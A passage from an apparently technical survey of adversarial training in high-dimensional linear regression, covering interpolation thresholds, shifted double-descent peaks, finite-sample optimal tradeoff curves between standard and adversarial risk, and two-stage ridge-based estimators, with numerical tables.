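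Other experiments show the opposite trend. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of various sizes, with perturbations that changed each pixel by at most a fixed amount. The adversarially trained networks made more errors on unaltered images than the ordinary ones, and the gap narrowed as the training set grew. In a regression problem they designed, with a regularisation penalty tuned separately for each method, the adversarially trained model had higher error on small samples but eventually lower error as the sample grew. They extrapolate that enough data would eliminate the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the linear model with noisy labels, no amount of data eliminates the added standard risk of k²σ²ε².

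When training data is scarce, adversarial training can even raise the error under attack. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) reports this effect on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, with an adversary that changes the illumination. Adversarial training raised the error under attack with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it with more. At 20 images, training with a larger attack budget made the network slightly less susceptible to the attack but raised its ordinary error by much more.

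The linear model can't account for these results. Its Euclidean adversary penalises the length of the weight vector, which is also the right correction for noise spread evenly over all directions. An adversary that changes the lighting of a photograph imposes a different penalty, and there is no general reason that penalty would correct what a network has wrongly learned from a small sample. The baseline also matters, because least squares has no regularisation and a well-chosen penalty of almost any kind improves on it. Compared with the best ridge regression, adversarial training doesn't lower SR at any δ in the table above.

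When δ is above 1, the benefit in the linear model also comes entirely from label noise. With σ = 0, least squares recovers the true weights exactly, so adversarial training cannot lower SR. Yet Tsipras and colleagues saw the clearest benefit on MNIST, which has few wrong labels. A network trained on a few MNIST images is closer to the case of fewer examples than weights, where least squares has a positive error even without noise.

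## Fewer examples than dimensions: exact fitting and the moving risk peak

With fewer examples than weights, least squares has infinitely many solutions that fit the training data exactly, because the weights can change by any vector orthogonal to all n training inputs without changing the training predictions. Adversarial training selects one of these solutions, however small its budget is.

### The shortest exact fit

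Since the adversary's error on an exactly fitted example is ε‖θ‖, a model that fits all the examples has a training objective of ε²‖θ‖². The best exact fit is therefore the shortest one, the minimum-norm interpolator:

θ̂ = Xᵀb, with b = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y

The trained model's objective is at most ε²‖θ̂‖², so its average squared error is at most ε²‖θ̂‖² and its length is at most ‖θ̂‖. As ε goes to 0, the trained model approaches an exact fit with length at most ‖θ̂‖, and the only such fit is θ̂.

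The risks of θ̂ follow from splitting the labels into signal and noise. The signal part of θ̂ is the projection of θ0 onto the space spanned by the n training inputs. This is a random n-dimensional subspace, so the projection keeps a fraction δ of the squared length of θ0 and loses the rest, (1 − δ)V² after division by p. The noise part has average squared length pσ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, and this trace converges to δ/(1 − δ). Therefore

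SR = σ² + V²(1 − δ) + σ²δ/(1 − δ)

N² = V²δ + σ²δ/(1 − δ)

With σ = V = 1 and one example for every two weights, SR is 2.5 and N² is 1.5. At a test budget of 0.5, AR is 2.5 + 0.375 + 1.545 = 4.42. The zero predictor has an SR and AR of 2, so its risk is lower than the interpolator's with or without an attack.

The first formula simplifies to σ²/(1 − δ) + V²(1 − δ). When V is above σ, the risk is lowest at δ = 1 − σ/V, where it equals 2σV, which is less than the zero predictor's risk of σ² + V². When V is at most σ, the interpolator has a higher standard risk than the zero predictor at every δ between 0 and 1.

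### How large a budget still gives an exact fit

Ridge regression reaches the interpolator only in the limit of a vanishing penalty. Adversarial training returns it for a whole range of positive budgets. To find the range, suppose that training leaves a small residual r on example i and fits the others exactly. This has two effects on the attacked errors:

- The error on example i rises by r.
- The weights get shorter, which lowers the attacked error on all n examples. Since ‖θ̂‖² = yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, changing the label y_i by r in the right direction shortens the weights by |b_i|r/‖θ̂‖. The n errors together fall by nε|b_i|r/‖θ̂‖.

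All n attacked errors start at the same value, ε‖θ̂‖, so to first order the sum of their squares falls only if their sum does. Leaving a residual on example i therefore doesn't pay if nε|b_i| ≤ ‖θ̂‖. The effects of several small residuals add up, so no combination pays if none does alone, and because the objective is convex no large change can help either. The interpolator is the trained model exactly when

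ε ≤ ‖θ̂‖/(n · max|b_i|)

*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) proved that a positive threshold exists for Euclidean attacks and for attacks that limit the change in each feature. A year later, Ribeiro and colleagues found the exact threshold for attacks measured in any norm, and their formula for Euclidean attacks is the one above. They proved that the interpolator is the solution below the threshold and never above it.

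The 2022 work also gives explicit lower bounds for the threshold, but these are wrong. One of them implies that the model interpolates at every budget below the smallest non-zero entry of X. For two training inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both with label 1, that entry is 1, but the exact threshold is √2/2 ≈ 0.707. At a budget of 0.9, the attacked squared errors sum to 3.24 for the interpolator (1, 1, 0) and only 2 for the zero predictor.

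With a single training example, the threshold equals the length of the input x. The zero predictor becomes optimal at the same budget, where the adversary can move the input to the origin, so the trained model jumps straight from an exact fit to zero.

The training error also jumps in larger experiments. With 60 examples and 200 independent Gaussian features, Ribeiro and colleagues lowered the budget step by step and measured the mean squared training error. The error of ridge regression declined gradually as its penalty shrank, but that of adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero at the calculated threshold. They saw the same transition in four other settings, including one where they predicted a trait of wheat plants from real genomic data. In the 2022 version of that experiment, they trained on 252 wheat lines with up to 16,000 genetic markers. With 1,000 markers, some well-tuned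 penalised methods predicted the trait in new plants much better than the corresponding interpolator, but the difference became small with more markers.

In the Gaussian experiments, the threshold rose as the number of features grew with n fixed at 60. Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a reason to expect interpolators with more features to be more robust, and they support it with a bound on the gap between the square roots of the adversarial and standard risks. The gap is at most ε_test/ε̄ times the square root of the training objective at budget ε̄, where ε̄ is the threshold. For an interpolator, the square root of the training objective is ε̄‖θ̂‖, so ε̄ cancels and the bound becomes ε_test‖θ̂‖. The interpolator is robust because its norm is small, and a high threshold does not tighten the bound further.

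They also give a case where more features make the interpolator less robust. If the interpolator has the smallest Euclidean norm but the adversary can change every feature by up to a fixed amount, the bound contains an extra factor of √p.

### The flat stretch shrinks as the problem grows

For Gaussian features one can calculate how the threshold depends on n. Let e_i be the error that the interpolator of the other n − 1 examples makes on example i. To fit example i as well, the weights must move along the part of x_i at right angles to the other inputs, and the coefficient of x_i in the new weights is

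b_i = e_i/(squared length of that part)

The perpendicular part lies in a space of p − n + 1 dimensions, so its squared length is close to (1 − δ)p. The error e_i is an error on a fresh example, so it is Gaussian with variance p·SR. Putting both into the condition for an exact fit gives

threshold ≈ T/G, with T = (1 − δ)N/(δ√SR)

Here G is the largest absolute value among n standard Gaussian variables, and N and SR are the interpolator's values. So the first example that training stops fitting is usually the one that the other examples predict worst.

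T depends only on δ and the noise, but G grows roughly as √(2 log n). With σ = V = 1 and δ = 0.5, T is 0.775, and the threshold is about 0.24 with 500 examples, 0.18 with 50,000 and 0.15 with five million. In the proportional limit the threshold goes to zero, so no positive budget gives a model that fits every example. This is consistent with the limiting equations, in which the exactly fitted fraction is erf(τ*/√2) and τ* approaches T/ε as ε goes to 0. The fraction is therefore close to 1 for small budgets but never equal to 1.

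The threshold falls so slowly that the flat stretch would still be visible in any experiment of realistic size. Even in the limit, the risks barely change until the budget is a sizeable fraction of T. At ε = T/3, only about 0.3% of the examples have a non-zero residual.

### Standard risk falls as the budget grows

Javanmard and colleagues plot standard risk against the training budget for several values of δ below 1, with σ = V = 1. In both theory and simulation, the risk falls as the budget goes from small to moderate values, and it falls more steeply when δ is closer to 1.

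The difference in steepness comes from T. At δ = 0.9, the interpolator has an SR of 10.1 and T is 0.11, so a budget of 0.25 is more than twice T. In a numerical solution of the limiting equations, this budget cuts SR to about 3.3. At δ = 0.5, the same budget leaves SR at 2.50.

The next table shows the trained model at δ = 0.5 over the whole range of budgets, again computed numerically with σ = V = 1.

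| Training budget ε | Examples fitted exactly | SR | AR at ε_test = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| limit as ε → 0 | 100% | 2.50 | 4.42 |
| 0.25 | 99.8% | 2.50 | 4.42 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 2.40 | 4.20 |
| 0.75 | 63% | 2.13 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 42% | 1.90 | 2.91 |
| 1.25 | 24% | 1.80 | 2.47 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| 1.98 and above | none (zero predictor) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

SR reaches its minimum of 1.786 at a training budget of about 1.36, close to the 1.781 of the best ridge regression. This training budget is nearly three times the test budget of 0.5 used in the last column. Training at the test budget removes only a small part of the interpolator's excess risk, because most examples are still easy to fit at that budget. Ribeiro and colleagues also observed in their experiments that the best training budget under attack was not always the test budget.

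When δ < 1, a small budget ε doesn't bring the first-order gain in SR that it brings when δ > 1. The fraction of examples with a non-zero residual shrinks faster than any power of ε as ε goes to 0, so the SR curve starts out flat.

### Why the risk peaks, and why the peak moves

In many models, test error first falls as the model grows, then rises to a peak around the size at which the model can just fit all the training data, and then falls again. This is called double descent. Javanmard and colleagues look for it by plotting SR against p/n = 1/δ.

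Without an adversary, the risk peaks at p/n = 1, where both σ²δ/(δ − 1) and the interpolator's SR diverge. This happens because the matrix of training inputs is nearly singular when n is close to p. The training inputs hardly vary in some directions, so the data contain little information about the weights there, but an exact fit still has to reproduce the noise in the labels.

The smallest singular value of X measures how much the inputs vary along the direction in their span where they vary least. When n is below p, it is close to √p − √n. With p = 1000, it is about 9.3 for 500 examples, 1.6 for 900 and of order 0.03 for 1,000. Fitting noise in a direction with singular value s adds about σ²/s² to N² and to SR. With σ = 1, the direction with the smallest singular value adds about 0.01 in the first case, 0.4 in the second and 1,000 in the third.

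Only the noise causes the peak. When σ = 0, the interpolator's SR is V²(1 − δ), which falls smoothly to zero as δ rises to 1.

This model also lacks the left half of the usual risk curve. Every feature carries signal, and V is the same at every p, so the smallest p/n gives the lowest SR. Javanmard and colleagues accordingly find the lowest risk where there are more examples than weights.

With adversarial training the curves still have a peak, but it is lower, and it moves to larger p/n as the budget grows. These are numerical solutions for σ = V = 1:

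| Training budget ε | p/n at the peak | SR at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | unbounded |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The penalty on length has its strongest effect near p/n = 1, where the interpolator is longest. T is close to zero there, so any fixed budget stops the model from fitting much of the noise, which removes the original peak. As p/n rises, the interpolator gets shorter and T grows. Once T is well above the budget, adversarial training returns nearly the interpolator, including the noise it fits. The peak now lies between these two regimes, where T is similar to the budget. At the three peaks in the table, T is 0.26, 0.59 and 1.4, for budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

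To the right of the peak, SR falls towards 2, the zero predictor's risk, because a few examples per thousand weights cannot improve or worsen the model's predictions much.

Javanmard and colleagues describe the peak's movement as a shift of the interpolation threshold, the point where the model begins to fit the training data exactly. This is accurate for small budgets, but at larger ones the peak no longer occurs at that threshold. At a budget of 1, the model at the peak leaves about a fifth of the examples with a non-zero residual.

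### Interpolation without noise

Noise explains why the interpolator does badly in the tables above, but even with noiseless labels it is not the best model under attack. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) compared the minimum-norm interpolator with ridge regression on Gaussian data with fewer examples than features. Its adversary is weaker than the one considered so far because it can only move inputs at right angles to θ0, which leaves the correct label unchanged. At a test budget of 0.4, the ridge penalty with the lowest adversarial risk was positive even without noise, and this penalty grew with the number of features per example. The paper derived the risks exactly in the proportional limit, and simulations with 1,000 examples matched.

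The result can be explained by splitting the error into a part along θ0 and a part perpendicular to it. A larger penalty shrinks the perpendicular part faster than it increases the part along θ0. Standard risk weights the two parts equally and is lowest with no penalty. The adversary exploits only the perpendicular part, so adversarial risk gives that part more weight.

A short calculation gives the same conclusion for the stronger adversary of the earlier sections. With σ = 0 and δ below 1, a small ridge penalty μ shrinks each component of the interpolator by a fraction proportional to μ. The interpolator has no error in the space spanned by the inputs, so the shrinkage adds a squared error of order μ² there, while N² falls in proportion to μ. AR increases with both the squared error and N², so a small enough penalty lowers it at every positive test budget.

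With V = 1, δ = 0.5 and a test budget of 0.4, the interpolator has a standard risk of 0.50 and an adversarial risk of 0.899. The best ridge model has a standard risk of 0.56 and a 6% lower adversarial risk, 0.845. When δ is above 1, noiseless data determine the true weights, which have the lowest adversarial risk for budgets up to 0.798. When δ is below 1, the part of θ0 that the data don't determine acts like label noise, and there is a tradeoff between the two risks at every budget.

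The effect is larger with more features per example. At eight features per example, the formula of Donhauser and colleagues gives the interpolator a risk of 1.09V² under their attack with a budget of 0.4, compared with V² for the zero predictor.

They leave adversarially trained regression out of the comparison because, they argue, training against unrestricted perturbations prevents interpolation. Such training does keep the adversarial training loss above zero, but when the perturbation budget is below the threshold, the trained model still fits the unperturbed data exactly and has the same weakness as the interpolator. With noiseless labels, δ = 0.5 and 500 examples, the threshold is about 0.31, so training at a budget of 0.25 returns the interpolator, although ridge regression with a suitable penalty has a lower risk under an attack of that size.

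Donhauser and colleagues found the same pattern in classification, where adversarially trained logistic regression was more robust with a positive ridge penalty than in the limit of zero penalty. They also removed hard-to-fit images from a set of handwritten 1s and 3s, so that little label noise remained, and trained a network with one hidden layer on 2,000 of the remaining images. The network was more robust when they stopped training early than when they trained it to convergence. These experiments use a different loss and a different attack from the linear regression model, so they show only that the effect also occurs outside that model.

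*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) points out that results about particular interpolators don't rule out more robust ones. Among linear models with Gaussian data, no interpolator is more robust than the minimum-norm one unless the learner knows something about θ0 in advance. Any other exact fit adds a vector orthogonal to all the inputs, and the data give no information about θ0 in that direction. On average this raises SR and N² by the same amount, so AR rises too.

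Nonlinear models can fit the training data exactly without this added risk. One such model matches the best ridge model except within a tiny ball around each training input, where it outputs the training label. A fresh input is typically about √(2p) away from each training input, so an adversary with a budget of order one can't move it into any of the balls. The model therefore has the same SR and AR as the ridge model when p is large. In this setting, the added risk comes from fitting the labels exactly with a linear function, which has to change its predictions everywhere to fit a single example.

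## The best tradeoff a finite sample allows, and the gap adversarial training leaves

With ten examples per weight, σ = V = 1 and a test budget of 0.5, adversarial training at a budget of 0.5 has an adversarial risk of 1.842. The lowest adversarial risk on the optimal curve is 1.758. Javanmard and colleagues plot their trained models against this curve and describe it as a lower bound for any estimator, but no method can reach it with ten examples per weight, because that many examples do not determine θ0. The difference between 1.842 and 1.758 comes partly from the lack of data and partly from the method. Separating the two requires the finite-sample optimal curve, the best pairs (SR, AR) that any method can reach from n = δp examples.

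### What the sample leaves unknown

"Any method" needs a qualification, because a method that ignores the data and always returns the same vector has the lowest possible SR if θ0 happens to equal that vector. To rule out such luck, suppose that each true weight is an independent Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance V², so that θ0 has no preferred direction. The learner knows this distribution but not the weights.

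Given the training data, the distribution of θ0 is again Gaussian. Its mean, the posterior mean, is

θ_B = (XᵀX + (pσ²/V²)·I)⁻¹Xᵀy

This is ridge regression with a penalty of σ²/(V²δ), the penalty that gives the lowest SR.

Some uncertainty about each weight remains. Let m be the remaining variance, averaged over the weights. (This m is unrelated to the one in the soft threshold.) To calculate m, take a single weight and add up the information about it, measured as 1 divided by the variance. Before any data, the information is 1/V². Each label then acts as a noisy measurement of the weight. The label noise contributes pσ² to the variance of the measurement error, and the uncertainty about the other weights contributes pm. Since a squared feature averages 1, an example adds 1/(p(σ² + m)) on average, and δp examples add δ/(σ² + m):

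1/m = 1/V² + δ/(σ² + m)

The errors of different labels are correlated, but the sum is still correct in the proportional limit if each label's error is the one that remains after using all the other labels. For σ = V = 1 the solution is m = (√(δ² + 4) − δ)/2, which is 0.414 at δ = 2 and 0.099 at δ = 10.

Dicker (2016), in *Ridge regression and asymptotic minimax estimation over spheres of growing dimension*, derived an equivalent closed form. He also proved that this ridge estimator is optimal without assuming that θ0 is Gaussian. In the limit, no method has a lower worst-case expected squared error over all θ0 of a given length. The proof uses symmetry to show that the worst case over a sphere is as hard as a uniformly random point on it. In high dimensions, such a point is almost indistinguishable from a Gaussian vector.

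The same symmetry makes the finite-sample curve relevant to a fixed θ0. Rotating the training inputs rotates the weights returned by least squares, ridge regression and adversarial training with Euclidean perturbations in the same way. The risks of any method with this property depend on θ0 only through its length, so the method can't beat the curve for any particular θ0. Dicker shows that when there are fewer examples than weights, such methods leave at least a fraction 1 − δ of the signal unlearned.

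### The finite-sample optimal curve

Consider any weight vector θ that the learner computes from the data. Its SR depends on the unknown θ0, but for large p it is close to its average over the remaining uncertainty, which is

SR = σ² + m + ‖θ − θ_B‖²/p

With known true weights, SR was σ² + ‖θ − θ0‖²/p. The new formula has the same form, with θ_B in place of θ0 and σ² + m in place of σ². The squared length of θ_B, divided by p, is V² − m, because the error θ0 − θ_B is uncorrelated with θ_B and the two squared lengths add up to V². AR depends only on SR and N, so the whole derivation for unlimited data carries over:

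**The finite-sample optimal curve is the unlimited-data curve with V² replaced by V² − m and σ² replaced by σ² + m.**

The models on it are scaled copies of the posterior mean, cθ_B, with risks

SR = σ² + m + (1 − c)²(V² − m)

AR = SR + ε_test²c²(V² − m) + 2k · ε_test · c · √(V² − m) · √SR

Having too little data thus has the same effect as turning part of the signal into label noise while leaving the variance of the labels, V² + σ², unchanged.

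These are the two ends of the curve for σ = V = 1 and a test budget of 0.5:

| δ | m | SR and AR at c = 1 | c with the lowest AR | SR and AR at that c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.414 | 1.414, 2.287 | 0.294 | 1.706, 1.953 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 1.099, 2.118 | 0.475 | 1.348, 1.816 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1.010, 2.055 | 0.513 | 1.245, 1.764 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.000, 2.048 | 0.517 | 1.233, 1.758 |

With less data, the model with the lowest adversarial risk has smaller weights. The posterior mean is already shorter than θ0, and the best scaling shortens it further because noise makes shrinkage more useful.

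At δ = 2, least squares has (SR, AR) = (2, 4.096), far from the curve. At δ = 10, it has (1.111, 2.275). Its SR is only 0.012 above that of the posterior mean, but its AR is 0.157 above, because fitting the noise makes the weight vector longer, which increases the damage the adversary can do.

### Lack of data and weakness of the method

The finite-sample curve splits the distance between a trained model and the unlimited-data curve into two parts. The next table shows this split for the lowest AR at a test budget of 0.5. The values for adversarial training come from solving the limiting equations numerically.

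| δ | Lowest AR with unlimited data | Lowest AR of any method at this δ | Adversarial training, best budget | Adversarial training, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.758 | 1.953 | 1.969 (budget 1.04) | 2.314 |
| 10 | 1.758 | 1.816 | 1.828 (budget 0.60) | 1.842 |
| 100 | 1.758 | 1.764 | 1.766 (budget 0.51) | 1.766 |

At δ = 2, limited data raises the lowest achievable adversarial risk (AR) by 0.195, and adversarial training with its best budget adds 0.016. Training with the test budget instead adds another 0.345. At δ = 10, the three increases are 0.058, 0.012 and 0.014. So most of the gap between a well-tuned adversarially trained model and the unlimited-data curve is unavoidable with the data available.

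Choosing the wrong budget can raise risk much more than using adversarial training does in itself. With two examples per weight, adversarial training with a budget of 0.5 gives a standard risk of 1.421 and an adversarial risk of 2.314. The posterior mean, which involves no adversary, has lower risks of 1.414 and 2.287.

### Adversarial training never lies exactly on the curve

The gap between adversarial training and the finite-sample curve is often small, but with noisy labels it is positive at every training budget between 0 and the budget at which the trained weights become zero.

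Suppose the trained pair did lie on the curve in the proportional limit. At a given weight norm, only a model pointing along θ_B has the lowest SR, so the trained weights would differ from some cθ_B by a vector whose length is negligible compared with √p. The matrix X stretches no vector by more than a factor of about √n + √p, so this small difference in weights would make only a small difference in predictions. The training residuals of the trained model and of cθ_B would therefore have the same distribution in the limit.

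The adversarially trained model can't be a scaled ridge model, because their training residuals have different distributions. Adversarial training fits a positive fraction of the training examples exactly, such as 8% at δ = 2 and a budget of 0.5. The residuals of a scaled ridge model are a linear combination of the labels and the ridge residuals, and they are Gaussian with positive variance. Only a fraction of about η of them are smaller than η√p in absolute value, and this fraction goes to 0 with η.

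With a training budget of 0, adversarial training is least squares, which is not on the curve either when δ is finite and above 1. With a large enough training budget, it returns the zero predictor, which is on the curve only if the test budget is so large that the curve ends at that predictor.

### The size of the gap

Exact calculation of the gap requires the limiting equations, but for large δ there is a simple formula. Expanding ‖θ − θ0‖² gives, for any weights whose component along θ0 is cθ0,

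SR = σ² + V² + N² − 2cV²

For a model on the finite-sample curve with norm N, cV² equals N√(V² − m). A trained model with the same norm therefore has an excess SR of

2(N√(V² − m) − cV²)

Now let the trained weights be cθ0 plus a random part of squared length d²p, so that N² = c²V² + d². For large δ, N is close to cV + d²/(2cV) and m is close to σ²/δ. The excess becomes

d²/c − cσ²/δ

It remains to find d². During training, each example pulls on the weights with a force proportional to its absolute error plus ε‖θ‖. Write ω² = σ² + (1 − c)²V² for the SR of the model with unlimited data, and κ = εN/ω for the adversary's part of the pull relative to the typical error. To leading order in 1/δ, the limiting equations give

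d² = (c²ω²/δ) · (1 + 2kκ + κ²)/(1 + kκ)²

and hence

excess SR = (c/δ) · (ω² · (1 + 2kκ + κ²)/(1 + kκ)² − σ²)

For σ = V = 1 and a training budget of 0.5, c is 0.517, ω² is 1.233 and κ is 0.233. The excess is then about 0.13/δ.

Two effects contribute to this gap. The larger one comes from shrinking the weights while fitting them. The penalty holds the model near cθ0, so the rest of the signal, (1 − c)x·θ0, stays in the training errors. In a finite sample this leftover signal correlates by chance with directions other than θ0, so it distorts the weights just as label noise does. The random part of the weights then reflects errors of variance ω² instead of σ². Ridge regression with a heavy penalty has the same defect, and its excess is c(1 − c)²V²/δ, or 0.121/δ in the example. Fitting first and scaling down afterwards avoids the problem, because the first fit leaves almost no signal in the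 errors.

The absolute-error term in the training objective causes the remaining 0.009/δ, about 7% of the total. For Gaussian errors, any loss other than squared error makes the fit noisier. The fraction (1 + 2kκ + κ²)/(1 + kκ)² measures this increase. It is 1 when κ = 0 and, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, larger otherwise. In the example it is 1.014, so the absolute-error term increases the random part of the weights by only 1.4%.

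At δ = 100 the numerical excess is 0.0012, and the formula gives 0.0013. The formula overestimates the gap in smaller samples. At the budgets with the lowest AR, the excess SR is 0.010 at δ = 10 and 0.015 at δ = 2.

The gap almost vanishes near the low-SR end of the curve, because c(1 − c)² is tiny when c is near 1. Adversarial training therefore nearly matches the best ridge regression on SR. The shared part of the gap is largest when the model shrinks the weights to about a third of their true values.

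### Why the test budget shrinks too little

With unlimited data, the training budget with the lowest adversarial risk equals the test budget, but in a finite sample it is larger. The difference is clearest in the budgets at which the models become zero, because these have exact formulas.

The zero predictor has the lowest AR of any model once the test budget reaches

√(π/2) · √((V² − m)/(V² + σ²))

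This is the unlimited-data threshold with the two replacements. The training budget at which adversarial training returns zero weights, calculated earlier, instead rises as the sample shrinks. These are the two thresholds for σ = V = 1:

| δ | Budget from which the zero predictor is best | Budget from which adversarial training returns it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.678 | 1.253 |
| 10 | 0.841 | 0.971 |
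| Unlimited | 0.886 | 0.886 |

With little data, the best method sets its weights to zero against a weaker adversary than it would with more data, because it can predict little and any non-zero weights give the adversary something to exploit. Adversarial training keeps non-zero weights against stronger adversaries than the best method does, because it fits chance correlations between features and labels.

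The implicit ridge penalty in adversarial training is also too weak for the test-time attack, even when the training budget is far below the budget that makes the weights zero. The penalty grows with the average absolute training residual, and fitting makes training residuals smaller than errors on fresh data.

A learner can correct for this by choosing the training budget on held-out data. For a test budget of 0.5, the best training budget is 1.04 at δ = 2 and 0.60 at δ = 10. At δ = 10, training at 0.5 instead raises AR by less than 1%.

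### Ridge regression and two-stage estimators

The calculation suggests fitting the best ridge regression and then scaling the weights down, which is simpler than adversarial training. Xing and colleagues proposed a two-stage estimator of this kind. Their optimality result gives only the order of the error, p/n. In the present model, adversarial training, ridge regression and the two-stage estimator all have errors of that order and differ in the constant in front of 1/δ, so the result can't distinguish between them.

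Dohmatob and Scetbon prove that, under attacks in any norm, a two-stage estimator has AR at most 2/(1 + k) ≈ 1.112 times the lowest possible, plus a term that depends on the squared errors in its estimates of θ0 and Σ. When the sample size is only proportional to the dimension, the error in the estimate of θ0 does not vanish, so the guarantee doesn't determine which method is better.

Xing (2023), in *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression*, studied a two-stage method in the proportional limit. The first stage is ridge regression on the labelled examples. The second stage generates unlimited new inputs, labels them with the first-stage model plus noise with the same variance as the true label noise, and runs adversarial training on them. For independent features, the second stage only multiplies the first-stage weights by a number below 1. If the first stage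 uses the ridge penalty with the lowest SR, the result is a scaled posterior mean, so it lies exactly on the finite-sample optimal curve.

However, the scaling it picks isn't quite the best one. Its second stage treats the first-stage weights as the true weights and uses a noise variance of σ², whereas the finite-sample curve uses σ² + m, which includes the error in the first-stage weights. The second stage therefore shrinks too little, though its shortfall is usually much smaller than that of adversarial training. The following table compares the AR of several methods at a test budget of 0.5 with σ = V = 1.

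| Method | AR at δ = 2 | AR at δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training at 0.5 | 2.314 | 1.842 |
| Adversarial training, best budget | 1.969 | 1.828 |
| Ridge regression, best penalty for AR | 1.969 | 1.827 |
| Least squares, then the best scaling | 1.977 | 1.816 |
| Ridge with the lowest SR, then a second stage with noise σ² | 1.959 | 1.816 |
| Same, with noise σ² + m | 1.953 | 1.816 |

Ridge regression and adversarial training have almost the same lowest AR, as the formula for the gap suggests. At δ = 10, even least squares followed by scaling does better than both. At δ = 2 it does worse, because scaling shrinks all directions equally and can't remove the extra noise that least squares adds in directions where the inputs vary little.

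Only the method in the last row reaches the finite-sample curve's lowest AR exactly, and it requires no search over penalties for each attack. Its first stage requires the noise level σ and the signal size V. Its second stage requires σ² + m, the first-stage model's SR, which cross-validation can estimate. Dicker estimates V from the average squared label, given the noise level, and shows that ridge regression does as well in the limit with this estimate as with the true V, provided that n/p does not approach 1.

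Xing's simulations agree with this account. In one, with 100 labelled examples, a test budget of 0.3 and no ridge penalty, the two-stage model had a lower AR than ordinary least squares. It also had a lower AR than adversarial training on the labelled examples when there were many more features than examples. With five features per example and σ = V = 1, adversarial training interpolates at every budget up to about 0.68. At 0.3 it returns the minimum-norm interpolator, while the second stage scales that interpolator down.

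Another simulation had 50 examples, 200 features, weights of length 1 and label noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Xing varied the first-stage ridge penalty to find the one that gave the lowest AR after the second stage. The best penalty was close to zero without an attack, about 1 at a budget of 0.3, about 3 at 0.5 and above the plot's range at 0.7. Xing conjectures that it rises because the second stage changes the relative importance of bias and variance.

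More specifically, the finite-sample curve suggests that the second stage shrinks too little because it uses the noise variance σ² and leaves out m. With one example for every four weights, m is 0.753V², while σ² is 0.01V². At a budget of 0.5, the second stage would keep 87% of the posterior mean, but the best model keeps 21%. A larger first-stage penalty makes up for some of the missing shrinkage. At a budget of 0.7 the best penalty is very large because the zero predictor has the lowest AR in this problem from a budget of 0.62 on. If the second stage used σ² + m, the first-stage penalty with the lowest SR would be the best one at every budget.

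Adversarial training has one possible advantage that the comparison with tuned ridge regression doesn't show. Its best budget depends less strongly on the noise than the best ridge penalty does. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) studies a related form of adversarial training for kernel methods, which fit nonlinear functions as linear models in a larger space of features. It proves risk bounds in which adversarial training adapts to the noise level, while kernel ridge regression needs to know the ratio of noise to signal to set its penalty equally well. If the penalty is set without knowing that ratio, the bound for ridge regression contains σ² plus the squared size of the signal. These are upper bounds on the risk, and the noise level is easy to estimate in the Gaussian model with more examples than weights. The advantage would matter more when there are too few data for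 cross-validation.

### When the weights have known structure

The finite-sample curve applies to learners with no information about the direction of θ0. A learner who knows that θ0 is sparse, meaning that most true weights are zero, can do better.

Suppose that only a tenth of the true weights are non-zero, that the learner knows which ones, and that V stays the same. The information argument then gives the same equation for m with 10δ in place of δ, because the same examples determine a tenth as many weights. With two examples per weight and σ = V = 1, the curve would start at an SR of 1.05 instead of 1.414, and its lowest AR at a test budget of 0.5 would be 1.79 instead of 1.953. A learner that knows only that some weights are zero has to find out which, so its results would normally fall between these two cases.

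Adversarial training with Euclidean perturbations can't benefit from sparsity, because rotating the inputs can turn a sparse θ0 into a dense one of the same length without changing the method's risks. Its limiting risks are therefore the same in both cases, and its gap to the best method is larger when θ0 is sparse.

A two-stage estimator can use the structure in its first stage, as Xing and colleagues did with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to zero. They prove that with s non-zero weights, the part of the error due to label noise falls from order pσ²/n to order sσ² log p/n. When features are correlated, the best model under attack may not be sparse, so the second stage can turn zeros back into non-zero weights.

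On the problem with 300 correlated features and ten non-zero weights described earlier, they compared the lasso with least squares as the first stage, using 200 examples and the known covariance matrix. Their AR again excludes the label noise:

| Test budget | Lowest possible AR | Least squares first | Lasso first | Zero predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 6.11 | 0.75 | 1.89 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 2.71 | 0.99 | 1.89 |
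| 2 | 1.31 | 1.49 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 1.61 | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.89 |

The lasso matters most at small budgets, where the best model shrinks little and first-stage errors carry over almost unchanged into the result. Its benefit was less reliable with 50 features, 300 examples and dense weights. At a budget of 0.5, the lasso gave an adversarial risk of 0.63, against 0.85 for least squares, but at 0.9 it gave 0.89 against 0.87. The lasso was tuned for ordinary prediction, which doesn't guarantee a good first-stage estimate when inputs are attacked.

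Adversarial training can itself exploit sparsity if the adversary may change every feature by up to a fixed amount. Training against this adversary penalises the sum of absolute weights, as the lasso does. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024) proves that, under a standard condition on the inputs, the resulting prediction error is of order s log p/n, which is the best possible up to a logarithmic factor. This bound is for unperturbed inputs, so it doesn't show that the trained model is near-optimal under attack.

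Low-dimensional structure in the inputs also changes the tradeoff. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) considers classification with features generated by a smaller number of hidden variables. It studies the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error on unperturbed inputs. Under certain conditions, the extra error caused by an attack goes to zero as the number of features grows. The independent-feature regression model has no such hidden variables, and an attack does the same harm to the predictor that uses the true weights however large p is.

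## Training by stochastic gradient descent on a stream of examples

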